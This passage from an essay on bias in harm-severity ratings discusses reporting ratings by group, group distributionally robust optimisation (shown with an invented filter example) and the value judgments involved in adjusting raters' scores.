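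Whichever panel a developer uses, it can report ratings separately by target group and rater group instead of publishing only an average. This can reveal gaps that an average hides, such as the one among Eaton and colleagues' American participants. Reporting doesn't reduce bias by itself, and in an ordinary dataset, ratings may differ between target groups because the events being rated differ. But separate results give outsiders a reason to run an identity-swap test, and reporting them takes little extra work if the developer has already recorded raters' demographics. Goyal and colleagues protected raters' privacy by leaving that information with an outside company and receiving only pseudonymised labels.

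### Protecting the worst-served group in training

Training usually minimises a model's average error, so a small group can get poor results without affecting the average much. An alternative, called group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error of whichever group the model serves worst:

minimise the largest of (error for group 1, error for group 2, …).

In this invented example, 90% of the cases in a dataset involve group A and 10% involve group B. A developer has to choose between two filters.

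| | Error for group A | Error for group B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 5% | 25% | 7.0% |
| Filter 2 | 8% | 12% | 8.4% |

Ordinary training selects filter 1, while the alternative method selects filter 2, which makes more mistakes overall but about half as many in group B. The alternative also requires knowing which group each case belongs to, and it may fit noise in the labels when a group has few cases.

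The method helps when a group has too few examples or when the majority's patterns don't apply to it. It can't correct biased labels. If raters underrate harms to group B, a filter that does the same will be scored as accurate. The developer would have to measure the error for group B against better labels, such as ones based on victims' own reports.

The same approach can protect groups of raters instead of targets, by minimising the model's disagreement with whichever group it matches worst. This would stop a large group from outvoting a small one, but it would also give a small group more influence when it is mistaken. There seems to be little evidence on how well either use works for severity ratings.

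Kennedy and colleagues dealt with rater effects differently, by training their model with each rater's estimated threshold as an extra input. This let the model learn to separate how hateful a comment was from how strict its rater was. The model would still learn any target effect that all the raters shared.

### Adjusting the scores

A developer that has measured a target effect could adjust the scores directly, but it is hard to decide what to adjust them to. In one of Cheek and Shafir's studies, participants rated Jordan 1.87 points lower when Jordan was poor than when Jordan was better off, and roughly halfway between when they didn't know Jordan's finances. A developer could close such a gap by raising the scores of poor victims, lowering those of better-off victims, or moving both to the middle. If poor people suffer more from these events, none of these adjustments goes far enough.

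Critics can fairly object that any adjustment builds in someone's view of whose suffering counts. For example, the Black annotators were quicker to see hate in comments about Black people. Adjusting each annotator's scores towards the average of all annotators would remove this difference. If most annotators were white, the adjusted scores would mainly reflect white annotators' views, and the developer might lose knowledge that the Black annotators had.

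Sachdeva and colleagues call such differences "sensitivity" rather than "bias" because there is no agreed correct answer to compare them with. But they also write that sensitivity can be desirable when it helps marginalised groups, and that they reject sensitivity that reinforces white supremacy. Deciding which sensitivity is desirable is a moral judgment that can't be derived from the Rasch model.

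A developer that leaves the scores alone is still making a value choice, because it adopts the views of whoever happened to do the rating. A better approach is to separate questions of fact from questions of value. If victims' reports show that raters have misjudged distress, the developer can correct for that without deciding whose distress matters more. It can then apply any further weighting as a separate, published step.

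Even an accurate estimate of distress may not be enough to set priorities. Cheek and Shafir argue that when poor people really have grown used to bad conditions, it may still be wrong to give their problems lower priority. On that view, a tenant who has grown used to a broken heater should not have to wait longer for a repair than one who is outraged by it.
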